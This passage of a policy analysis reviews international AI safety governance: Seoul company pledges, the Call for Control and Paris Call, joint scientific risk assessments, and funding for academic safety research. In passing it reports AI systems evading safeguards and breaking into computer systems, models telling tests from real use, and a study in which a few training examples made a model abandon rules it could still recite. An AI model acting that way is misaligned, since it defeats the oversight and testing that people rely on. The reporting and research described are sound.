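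The fourth duty is the most demanding, since it could oblige a company to abandon a product on which it had spent billions. But the company sets the threshold and judges whether the model has reached it. A company can also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercially valuable information. The text names no penalty and no body to check compliance.

### Who published, and how much they said

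*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese companies and five from elsewhere, so a Chinese refusal to follow a Western standard does not fully explain the missed deadline.

Three of the 12 published frameworks predate the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its first version a few days before the meeting. The pledge may have prompted the other nine. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the week or so before the Paris summit opened, though xAI's was only a draft. The timing suggests that the deadline had some effect, at least on companies that wanted to avoid embarrassment at the summit.

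Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the contents of the 12 documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, using standards from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: how the company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible.

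The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not doing what a competitor already did, which they could have fixed without new research. Almost none of the frameworks included a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a clear description of the capability that would make the company pause development. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether a company has broken the fourth Seoul commitment.

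Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Nuclear operators can use decades of records to estimate how often a valve will fail, but nobody has comparable records for an AI model escaping control. The study also graded documents, so a company with careful engineers but a vague framework would score badly. Vagueness is still a failing, because these documents are meant to let others hold companies to account. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to establish whether it had done what it promised.

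Companies had a similar record on an earlier set of promises, which they made to the Biden White House from July 2023 onwards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had done what they promised. The average was a little over 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, each with at least 66%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, though some may have good security that they don't describe in public.

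The Forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, which may have helped its members. But these members are also among the largest and richest companies in the group, and could probably have written the documents without it. Companies that joined in the first round generally scored higher than later ones. Extra time may not explain the difference, since the second group had also had over 15 months. The study suggests that the first group's practices were probably closer to the commitments from the start. If so, some of the apparent compliance comes from companies promising to do what they already did.

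### How the frameworks have changed

Companies have continued to revise their frameworks, sometimes to cover more risks. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation of people to the risks it tracks.

Other revisions weakened the promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. But the same revision also introduced the regular risk reports that METR has since reviewed.

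The Seoul commitments make no exception for what competitors do. Both companies reason as one would expect from the race models, and their argument is reasonable for one company to make. But if every signatory makes it, the fourth duty will never stop any of them.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at the UN, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They cited recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards in tests and breaking into real computer systems.

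The Call for Control asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

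Asking companies for "mandatory" testing is odd, because only a government can make testing mandatory for all of them. The signatories could pass such laws at home, and the EU countries among them already have the AI Act. But few frontier developers are based in the signatories' countries. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list of signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

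The text has no timetable or penalties, and it leaves verification to an institution that governments have only been asked to consider. It also doesn't define the thresholds that would bring states together, although ministers in Seoul had set themselves that task more than two years earlier. In a separate appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments in September 2025 to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. A year later they had not done so, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

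### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron held a meeting of about 50 people, mostly by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which both companies and governments signed.

Executives from seven companies took part, but ten companies signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the Canadian government's list: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Another signatory's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Several of the ten are not frontier developers. Synthesia, for instance, makes video production software. The six governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.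 Four non-profits also signed, including SaferAI.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not on Canada's list of signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to take up AI when his country chairs the G20 in 2027. The list of participants included no official EU representative, dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reported, although the EU has the only law of its kind that covers several of the signatories.

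ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes what the signatories agreed to do. Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Together they will develop a common way to evaluate models, drawing on the Network's work, and improve early warnings of serious incidents. They will also publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in one public repository.

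The repository is the most promising part, because it would be easy to see whether a company had contributed, although a company could still decide that an embarrassing result was too sensitive to publish. The Atlantic Council had argued in July that without common reporting standards, countries can hardly compare risks or learn from each other's failures.

Compared with the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call covers more and specifies less:

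| | Seoul commitments (2024) | Call for Control (2026) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 companies | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Six governments, ten companies, four non-profits |
| Timetable | Framework due by February 2025 | None | None announced |
| Penalties | None | None | None announced |
| Who verifies compliance | Nobody named | Possibly a future UN institution | Nobody named; outside experts evaluate models |
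| When to hold back a model | When the company can't keep risk below its own threshold | States would meet at thresholds still to be defined | No trigger announced |

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks effective enforcement. If the Seoul deadline got the slower companies to act, the lack of a timetable in the Paris text may prove as damaging as the lack of penalties, and a timetable would be much easier to add.

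### Whether pledges lead to law

Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that they establish what responsible companies do, and that legislators can later require it of everyone. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is the best example. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and those that don't can be taken to court and fined up to $1 million for a violation. Companies that ignored the Seoul deadline faced no such penalty. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a similar framework.

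The idea may not have come only from the Seoul pledge, since legislators could have copied it from the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in 2023. The law also shares a weakness of the pledge, because each company still writes its own framework and can comply easily by promising little. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks therefore matter more now than when the frameworks were purely voluntary.

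Britain has so far relied on pledges rather than law. In May 2024, only weeks after Politico's report on the missing access, Computer Weekly asked the technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when the government would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". More than two years later, testing is still voluntary, though Britain has built a strong institute to do it.

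In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, supports everything in the Paris Call but says it will never work without regulators to follow it up. He points to Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier but decided the case didn't meet its own standard for telling the police. No international pledge covered that decision, so the case is better evidence for a legal duty to report than against pledges. The Canadian government also has a financial interest in Cohere, one of the companies it would regulate. It announced a $1.6 billion investment in the company shortly before both signed the Paris Call.

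Pledges can also draw attention away from laws that already exist. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce European law and the laws against hacking now, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. Prison would require proof of what an executive knew or intended, which may be hard to find when an AI agent breaks into a system on its own. The Paris Call's promise to clarify liability is therefore one of its more useful parts. Each of the six governments that signed it could begin drafting a liability law without waiting for the United States or China.

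## Joint scientific assessments of AI risk

Governments can't agree on when a model is too dangerous unless they broadly agree on what it can do. Since 2024, experts from many countries have tried to give them common evidence through the International AI Safety Report, a United Nations scientific panel and a series of meetings in Singapore. The experts control the final text in all three, whereas governments approve the summary line by line at the UN's climate panel, the best-known body of this kind.

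### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for the report. The British government commissioned it and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair picks the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on scope and wording. Each country invited to Bletchley can nominate one person to an advisory panel, as can the UN, the EU and the OECD.

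The nominees are a mix of scientists and officials. In July 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, China's nominee was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan's was a Sony executive and the American one was a lawyer at the Commerce Department. Such a panel is probably better at telling the writers what governments will find useful than at catching technical mistakes.

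Other reviewers do more of the technical checking. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition with a team of more than 30, describe these steps:

1. Outside specialists review early drafts.
2. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on the combined draft.
3. The writers and the chair decide which comments to act on.

The 2024 rules, which applied to the first report, also cover disagreements. The chair first looks for wording that the whole panel can accept and, if there is none, decides alone. Members who still object, including government nominees, can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix, but they can't remove a finding.

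OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2026 edition, but no Chinese developer did. Companies know the most about the newest models but also have a commercial interest in how serious the risks sound. The report makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

### Two editions and the updates between them

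An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Writing of the full edition ended in early December. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored far higher than earlier models on several hard reasoning tests, and Bengio had to add a note about the results before publication.

The team now publishes short updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, a month later, covered safeguards. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the second update found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but that it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked.

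The second full edition, published in February 2026, has a narrower scope than the first, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It concentrates on risks from the most capable models, partly to avoid repeating the work of the new UN panel. It also adds scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, because policymakers can't use research on existing models to determine what models will do in 2030.

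Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. They also report that testing before release had become less reliable because more models could distinguish tests from real use.

The United States supported the first edition but not the second. The July 2025 list had nominees or vacant places for 30 countries, including the United States and China. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still gave the number as 30 in November. The February edition names 29, all but the United States. Bengio said the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether the government objected to the content or was withdrawing from international projects in general, as it had just done with the World Health Organization.

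The withdrawal probably had little effect on the text, since researchers at Harvard, Stanford and MIT helped write it and American companies reviewed it. The loss is mainly political, because the government with the most power over frontier developers no longer supports the assessment.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, together with an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Each year the panel must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without recommending policies. It can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects.

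After an open call for candidates, the secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed 40 members for the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A week later in Delhi, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026). The panel can only describe evidence, so the objection fits it poorly. It applies slightly better to the Dialogue, where governments discuss policy but can't make binding rules.

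The members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and Russia, Iran and Israel have one each. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs.

Governments argued about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and more say in who joined it, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. They settled on a vague resolution that left the panel's working rules undecided.

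Almost everyone wanted to keep the panel independent of large technology companies, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for American ones. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya and a research leader at Google DeepMind. Members promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, but a member may still hesitate to criticise an employer.

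The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) produced its first report, which it calls preliminary, about three months after first meeting in March. Members met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. They affirm "broad" agreement with the findings but don't have to endorse every point. A reader can't tell which findings they disagreed on, whereas the Safety Report's rules allow footnotes for disagreements.

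The UN report is much broader than the Safety Report, covering farming, education, jobs, human rights and children as well as dangerous models. It mainly warns that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing abilities. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A free assessment by scientists they helped appoint may be more useful to those countries than to Britain or the United States, which have their own institutes.

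The panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes a programme of government speeches, side events and discussions on four groups of themes, with the aim of sharing best practice and closing the digital divide. The next dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, when the panel's next annual report is due (United Nations, 2026).

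### What researchers agreed on in Singapore

The Singapore Consensus addresses what safety researchers should work on, which is an easier question than those the other two assessments cover. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss this question. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None of them spoke for their employers.

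A committee of eight drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), basing it on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing research plans. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the committee revised the text several times to keep to points of broad agreement. The final document sorts research into three areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

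They also point out "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aircraft safety. They cite Bucknall and colleagues for examples, including ways to verify claims about AI, standards for managing risk and some evaluations.

A second meeting in May 2026 drew people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei among its contributors, so the Singapore meetings reach Chinese companies that the Safety Report's review does not. It lists no one from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

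The 2026 version adds a fourth area, helping society withstand AI failures and misuse, because prevention had failed too often. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. They include giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

Agreement on research priorities doesn't commit anyone to spend money or delay a product, and it leaves the hardest questions open. Ministers promised in Seoul to agree on risk thresholds, but the 2026 version lists this among the problems that still need research.

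The three assessments are less independent than they look. Bengio has a leading role in all of them. Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, who help steer the Singapore Consensus, also advise on the Safety Report, and India's nominee to the Safety Report sits on the UN panel. This overlap helps the groups avoid duplicating work, but it also means their shared warning that safeguards are falling behind is weaker evidence for policymakers than three independent warnings would be.

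### How the climate panel does it

The British government said that the practices of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the Safety Report's rules. The main difference is who makes the final decision on the text. In the IPCC, governments agree on a report's outline and nominate authors. Scientists choose among the nominees, write the chapters and revise them after reviews by experts and governments. Delegates from the 195 member countries then meet and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters.

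| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | Singapore Consensus | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The organisers | Scientists elected by governments, mostly from governments' nominees |
| Who has the final say | The chair | The panel | The committee, after comments from participants | Governments, for the summary |
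| What happens to disagreement | Footnote or appendix, under the 2024 rules | A general disclaimer | The text keeps to broad agreement | Delegates negotiate the wording |
| How often | About yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs | Yearly so far | Every six or seven years |

Line-by-line approval makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings, because its own delegates accepted them. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate treaty two years later. Its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming found that limiting warming to that level would require net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050. Britain's official climate advisers drew on the report when they recommended the net-zero target that Parliament made law in 2019.

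Approval doesn't bind anyone, however. Two months after delegates approved the IPCC's 2018 report, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" it. Governments can also remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from an IPCC summary, though the charts stayed in the full report. If governments had approved the UN panel's AI report in the same way, they might well have cut its estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%.

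A cycle of six or seven years would be far too slow for AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, if AI could complete half-hour tasks at the start of a six-year cycle, it could complete tasks of more than 500 hours by the end, about three months of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a government relying on the previous assessment would be planning for a very different technology.

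Most of those years go into writing and reviewing thousands of pages. The approval meeting usually takes a week or two, so governments could approve a few pages of findings on AI every year. The need for unanimity is the greater obstacle, because a government that rejects the whole project could block every sentence. Under the Safety Report's rules, the United States could withdraw only its own support.

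The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offers a compromise. Experts would publish preliminary reports twice a year. An advisory council could then amend and approve the annual report by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, and could add dissenting footnotes. No single country could block the text, but a large enough group of governments could still weaken a finding they disliked. Readers could compare the final text with the experts' earlier draft, which would already be public.

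### Effects on policy and companies

It is hard to show that any of these assessments has changed a law or a company's practice. There is some evidence of an indirect effect in California, where the state's law on safety frameworks drew on recommendations from a group of experts appointed by the governor. The group's 2025 report on frontier AI policy cited the International AI Safety Report, though it also cited many other sources.

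The Safety Report's influence in Europe is just as difficult to judge. Bengio led the report and also helped write the EU's Code of Practice, so similar ideas in the two documents may come more from their shared author than from officials reading the report. Its effect on other researchers is clearer, since the Singapore committee used it as a main source for its draft.

The case that the assessments influenced companies is weaker. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the Seoul pledge had already included a deadline for publishing them. Bengio told Transformer that it was up to policymakers to act next, because AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks.

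The 2026 Singapore Consensus states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to adopt them. If that is right, a law or a customer that requires companies to use these methods will do more to prevent such incidents than another scientific assessment.

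## Shared funding and computing for academic research

University researchers can check an AI company's claims only if they can afford the experiments. Most can't train a large model, and they need the owner's permission to study a closed one. Governments and companies offer them pooled grants, time on public supercomputers and free access to models, and each kind of help gives someone else a say in what they study.

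### What a university group can use

In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal of Brown University and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. The respondents typically had between one and eight GPUs, the processors used to train AI, and only about a tenth could use Nvidia's H100, the leading chip at the time. A year later, xAI had about 200,000 GPUs at one site in Memphis.

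Skill makes up for some of the difference in computing power. Khandelwal and colleagues worked out how to retrain a small language model on four GPUs in 18 days, while the original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. But Meta needed about 31 million GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) to train Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's first joint exercise. A group with eight GPUs would need more than 400 years to complete that many GPU-hours.

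Companies also hire most new AI PhDs. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

Some safety research needs little computing. A mathematician can work on a proof by hand, and a team can test a finished model by paying only for its responses. The shortage of computing matters most for experiments on how training changes a model's behaviour, because researchers have to train the models themselves, usually many times.

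### The Alignment Project

The largest pooled fund for this kind of work is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with £15 million. It pays for research on making AI do what people intend and keeping it under human control. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners had brought the total to £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners, along with Canadian and Australian public bodies and several charities.

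More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. The successful teams came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get cloud computing, credits for using companies' models and regular advice from UK AISI's researchers. At the launch, the UK government said AWS would provide up to £5 million in cloud credits.

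UK AISI has most of the influence over which projects win. Its staff, acting as "research sponsors", judge short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. They then spend several weeks helping each shortlisted team write a full proposal. A separate panel assesses the full proposals, because sponsors might argue for those they helped write, and a selection board makes the decision. But *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* from UK AISI also lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company could favour research that suits it without overruling anyone. OpenAI's gift became public on the same day as the grants, so it's unclear how much say OpenAI had in the first round.

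Some of the Project's advisers have interests in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won a grant to build an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. Other advisers include Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and a Google DeepMind scientist. The field is small, and a board without such ties would probably know less about it. UK AISI considers conflicts of interest throughout the selection, and publishing who stepped aside from which decision would settle most doubts.

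Researchers funded by the Alignment Project own what they produce. In return, the Project gets a free worldwide licence to use the results and can pass that right on to others, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). It could presumably let the companies that fund it use a new method too, which would help if the aim is for developers to adopt it. The institute told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the individual project and the source of its funding, and that they should ask before publishing.

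The other weakness is that the grants are short. The Project recommends grants of six to 24 months and won't fund a full four-year PhD. In February the government promised a second round that summer, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The institute does expect to run other academic grants. Still, one round offers little reassurance about the third and fourth years to a professor deciding whether to move a laboratory into alignment research.

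### What one grant paid for

The Project has already helped fund a finding that AI developers may not have wanted. *Alignment Pretraining* had reported good results from training a model on artificial texts before its usual safety training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well motives learned this way survive later training.

Researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses crews for trading voyages. They gave one model documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when doing so costs more. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same answer. In later tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

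They repeated the experiment after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, and the model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the rules, and its answers ranked them above profit, so a tester who only talked to it would have noticed nothing wrong.

The documents had some effect on rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The largest model followed those rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated text. A 53% rate is hardly enough to rely on for behaviour that nobody can demonstrate in advance.

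Baines and colleagues could do this because others had published their models and training data. They started from open-weight models made by Google and China's Z.ai, and used training data from OLMo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. They couldn't find out how frontier companies use the method, and a larger grant wouldn't have changed that. They based their version on public descriptions, accept that companies may do it differently, and ask them to disclose more.

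### The AI Safety Fund

Companies are more directly involved in the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in October 2023 with four philanthropic partners and a little over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* presented the fund as one way for the companies to keep their promise to the White House to help outsiders find flaws in their models.

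The Meridian Institute, an outside body, initially ran the AI Safety Fund with an advisory committee that was to include people from AI companies. It chose the first recipients by invitation in 2024. Later that year it held an open competition for grants of $350,000 to $600,000 in biosecurity and cybersecurity. The fund's *RFP* (2024) stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticising them would not disqualify an applicant.

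After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over managing grants for research on its members' products. The promise about critics may still hold, but applicants have less reason to trust it than when Meridian made it.

In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that had received a total of over $5 million. They include four universities in the United States and Canada, and Apollo Research, which is building software to detect AI agents that secretly work against their instructions. SecureBio, the non-profit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is also a recipient, so Anthropic helps fund one of its own reviewers, although the money comes from a pool with other donors.

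The AI Safety Fund asked applicants to release their results under open licences unless that would be dangerous. In *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024), the Frontier Model Forum also promised to put the findings on the fund's website. The December 2025 announcement gave project titles but no results, so it's hard to judge from it what the first round achieved. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

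The fund's rules also limit what researchers can study. The first two rounds covered only models that companies had already deployed. This made the work easier to arrange, since nobody needed access to an unreleased model, but it also ruled out studies before release, when a finding could still change the decision to launch.

### Public computers

Governments can give academics computing time without asking an AI company. Four programmes matter most:

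| Programme | Size | How researchers get time | Who can apply | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot since 2024 | More than 400 projects by autumn 2025, using computers and services from federal agencies, companies and non-profits | The National Science Foundation and its partners review proposals | Researchers based in the United States | A priority in the first call; no fixed share known |
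| US Energy Department's Genesis Mission | 17 national laboratories and, by December 2025, 24 partner organisations | The department sets the challenges | Mainly the laboratories and their partners, after vetting | Not among the six priority fields in the founding order |
| Europe's AI Factories | 19 sites by October 2025 | Up to 5,000 GPU-hours for a trial and 50,000 for a medium project; more after a fuller review | Organisations in the EU and associated countries | No fixed share known |
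| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and a smaller machine in Cambridge | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours by a quick route; competitions for more | Researchers based in Britain | UK AISI has priority access |

These allocations are generous for a university group but tiny by company standards. All of Isambard-AI running at once could supply 10,000 GPU-hours in under two hours, and Meta used about 3,000 times that amount to train Llama 3.1 405B. Still, 10,000 GPU-hours is enough to retrain a small model repeatedly or test a large open-weight model thoroughly.

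Public spending on NAIRR has fallen far short of the plans. In 2023 a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million for a centre to run the programme. The pilot has depended heavily on gifts, including $30 million in technology from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society. Researchers who apply for public resources can therefore end up using tools that a company chose to donate.

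The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Its priority fields include fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI are among its partners. Google DeepMind began by offering scientists at all 17 national laboratories early access to its AI "co-scientist", a system that suggests hypotheses. The mission is mostly about using AI for science, so university researchers who want to study AI safety will find more suitable support elsewhere.

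Most of these machines serve the countries that pay for them. A researcher in Nairobi could apply to the Alignment Project but could not apply to lead a NAIRR project or to use Isambard-AI alone, even though Kenya belongs to the Network. The EU goes further, linking non-member countries such as Britain and Switzerland to its AI Factories. The US Energy Department also has an older programme, INCITE, that awards time on the department's largest supercomputers to scientists from any country by peer review. The obstacle to sharing is therefore mainly political, and a government that wanted to open a small part of its AI computing to foreign safety researchers could use INCITE as a model.

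### Help directly from companies

Academics can't use publicly funded computers to run a model whose owner keeps the weights private. They need access from the company, which mostly comes as credits. OpenAI's research access programme offers up to $1,000 worth, enough for a modest set of tests. In 2025 the company also promised $50 million in grants, computing and model access to NextGenAI, a group of 15 institutions including Harvard, MIT and Oxford.

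Sometimes the company also chooses the projects. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites outside teams to propose ways of using AI against biological threats and asks how they will share their results. OpenAI reviews the proposals itself and is particularly interested in projects that also find new ways for AI to support the life sciences. Such findings would be useful to OpenAI because it sells AI to biologists. A team that suspected AI was the wrong tool for a biodefence problem would struggle to write a strong proposal.

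Researchers can also lose access to a company's model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a model for writing code that about 100 academic papers had used. The withdrawal would have made those experiments impossible to repeat. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex available to them through its research programme. If Codex had been an open-weight model, they could have kept their own copy.

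Company rules can also discourage the most useful tests. A researcher who studies jailbreaks has to send a model harmful requests, as an attacker would, and the company may close the researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith safety research and to let someone outside the company decide who gets access. National AI institutes could do this, since they already vet researchers for grants.

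### Who decides in open model projects

Researchers can avoid much of this dependence by building a model together. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects, some run by a company and others by volunteers. Participation tended to be narrow while a group was building a model and to widen after release, when anyone could adapt it.

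More than 1,000 people from 66 countries joined BigScience, a project coordinated by Hugging Face to train a language model. The French government subsidised time on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. Volunteers divided into working groups on subjects such as data, evaluation and law, and a much smaller engineering team ran the training. BigScience released the model, BLOOM, in 2022 under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses.

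A thousand people can discuss which languages a model should include, but a few engineers have to decide what to do when a training run fails at night. Whoever provides the computer can also block plans, because the available computing hours limit the model's size.

Marin, a newer project that began at Stanford, does its work in public from the start. Contributors propose experiments and review each other's code on GitHub, and anyone can follow the results as they come in, including the failures that companies usually keep private. A core team still decides which experiments get the limited computing time, much of which Google provides.

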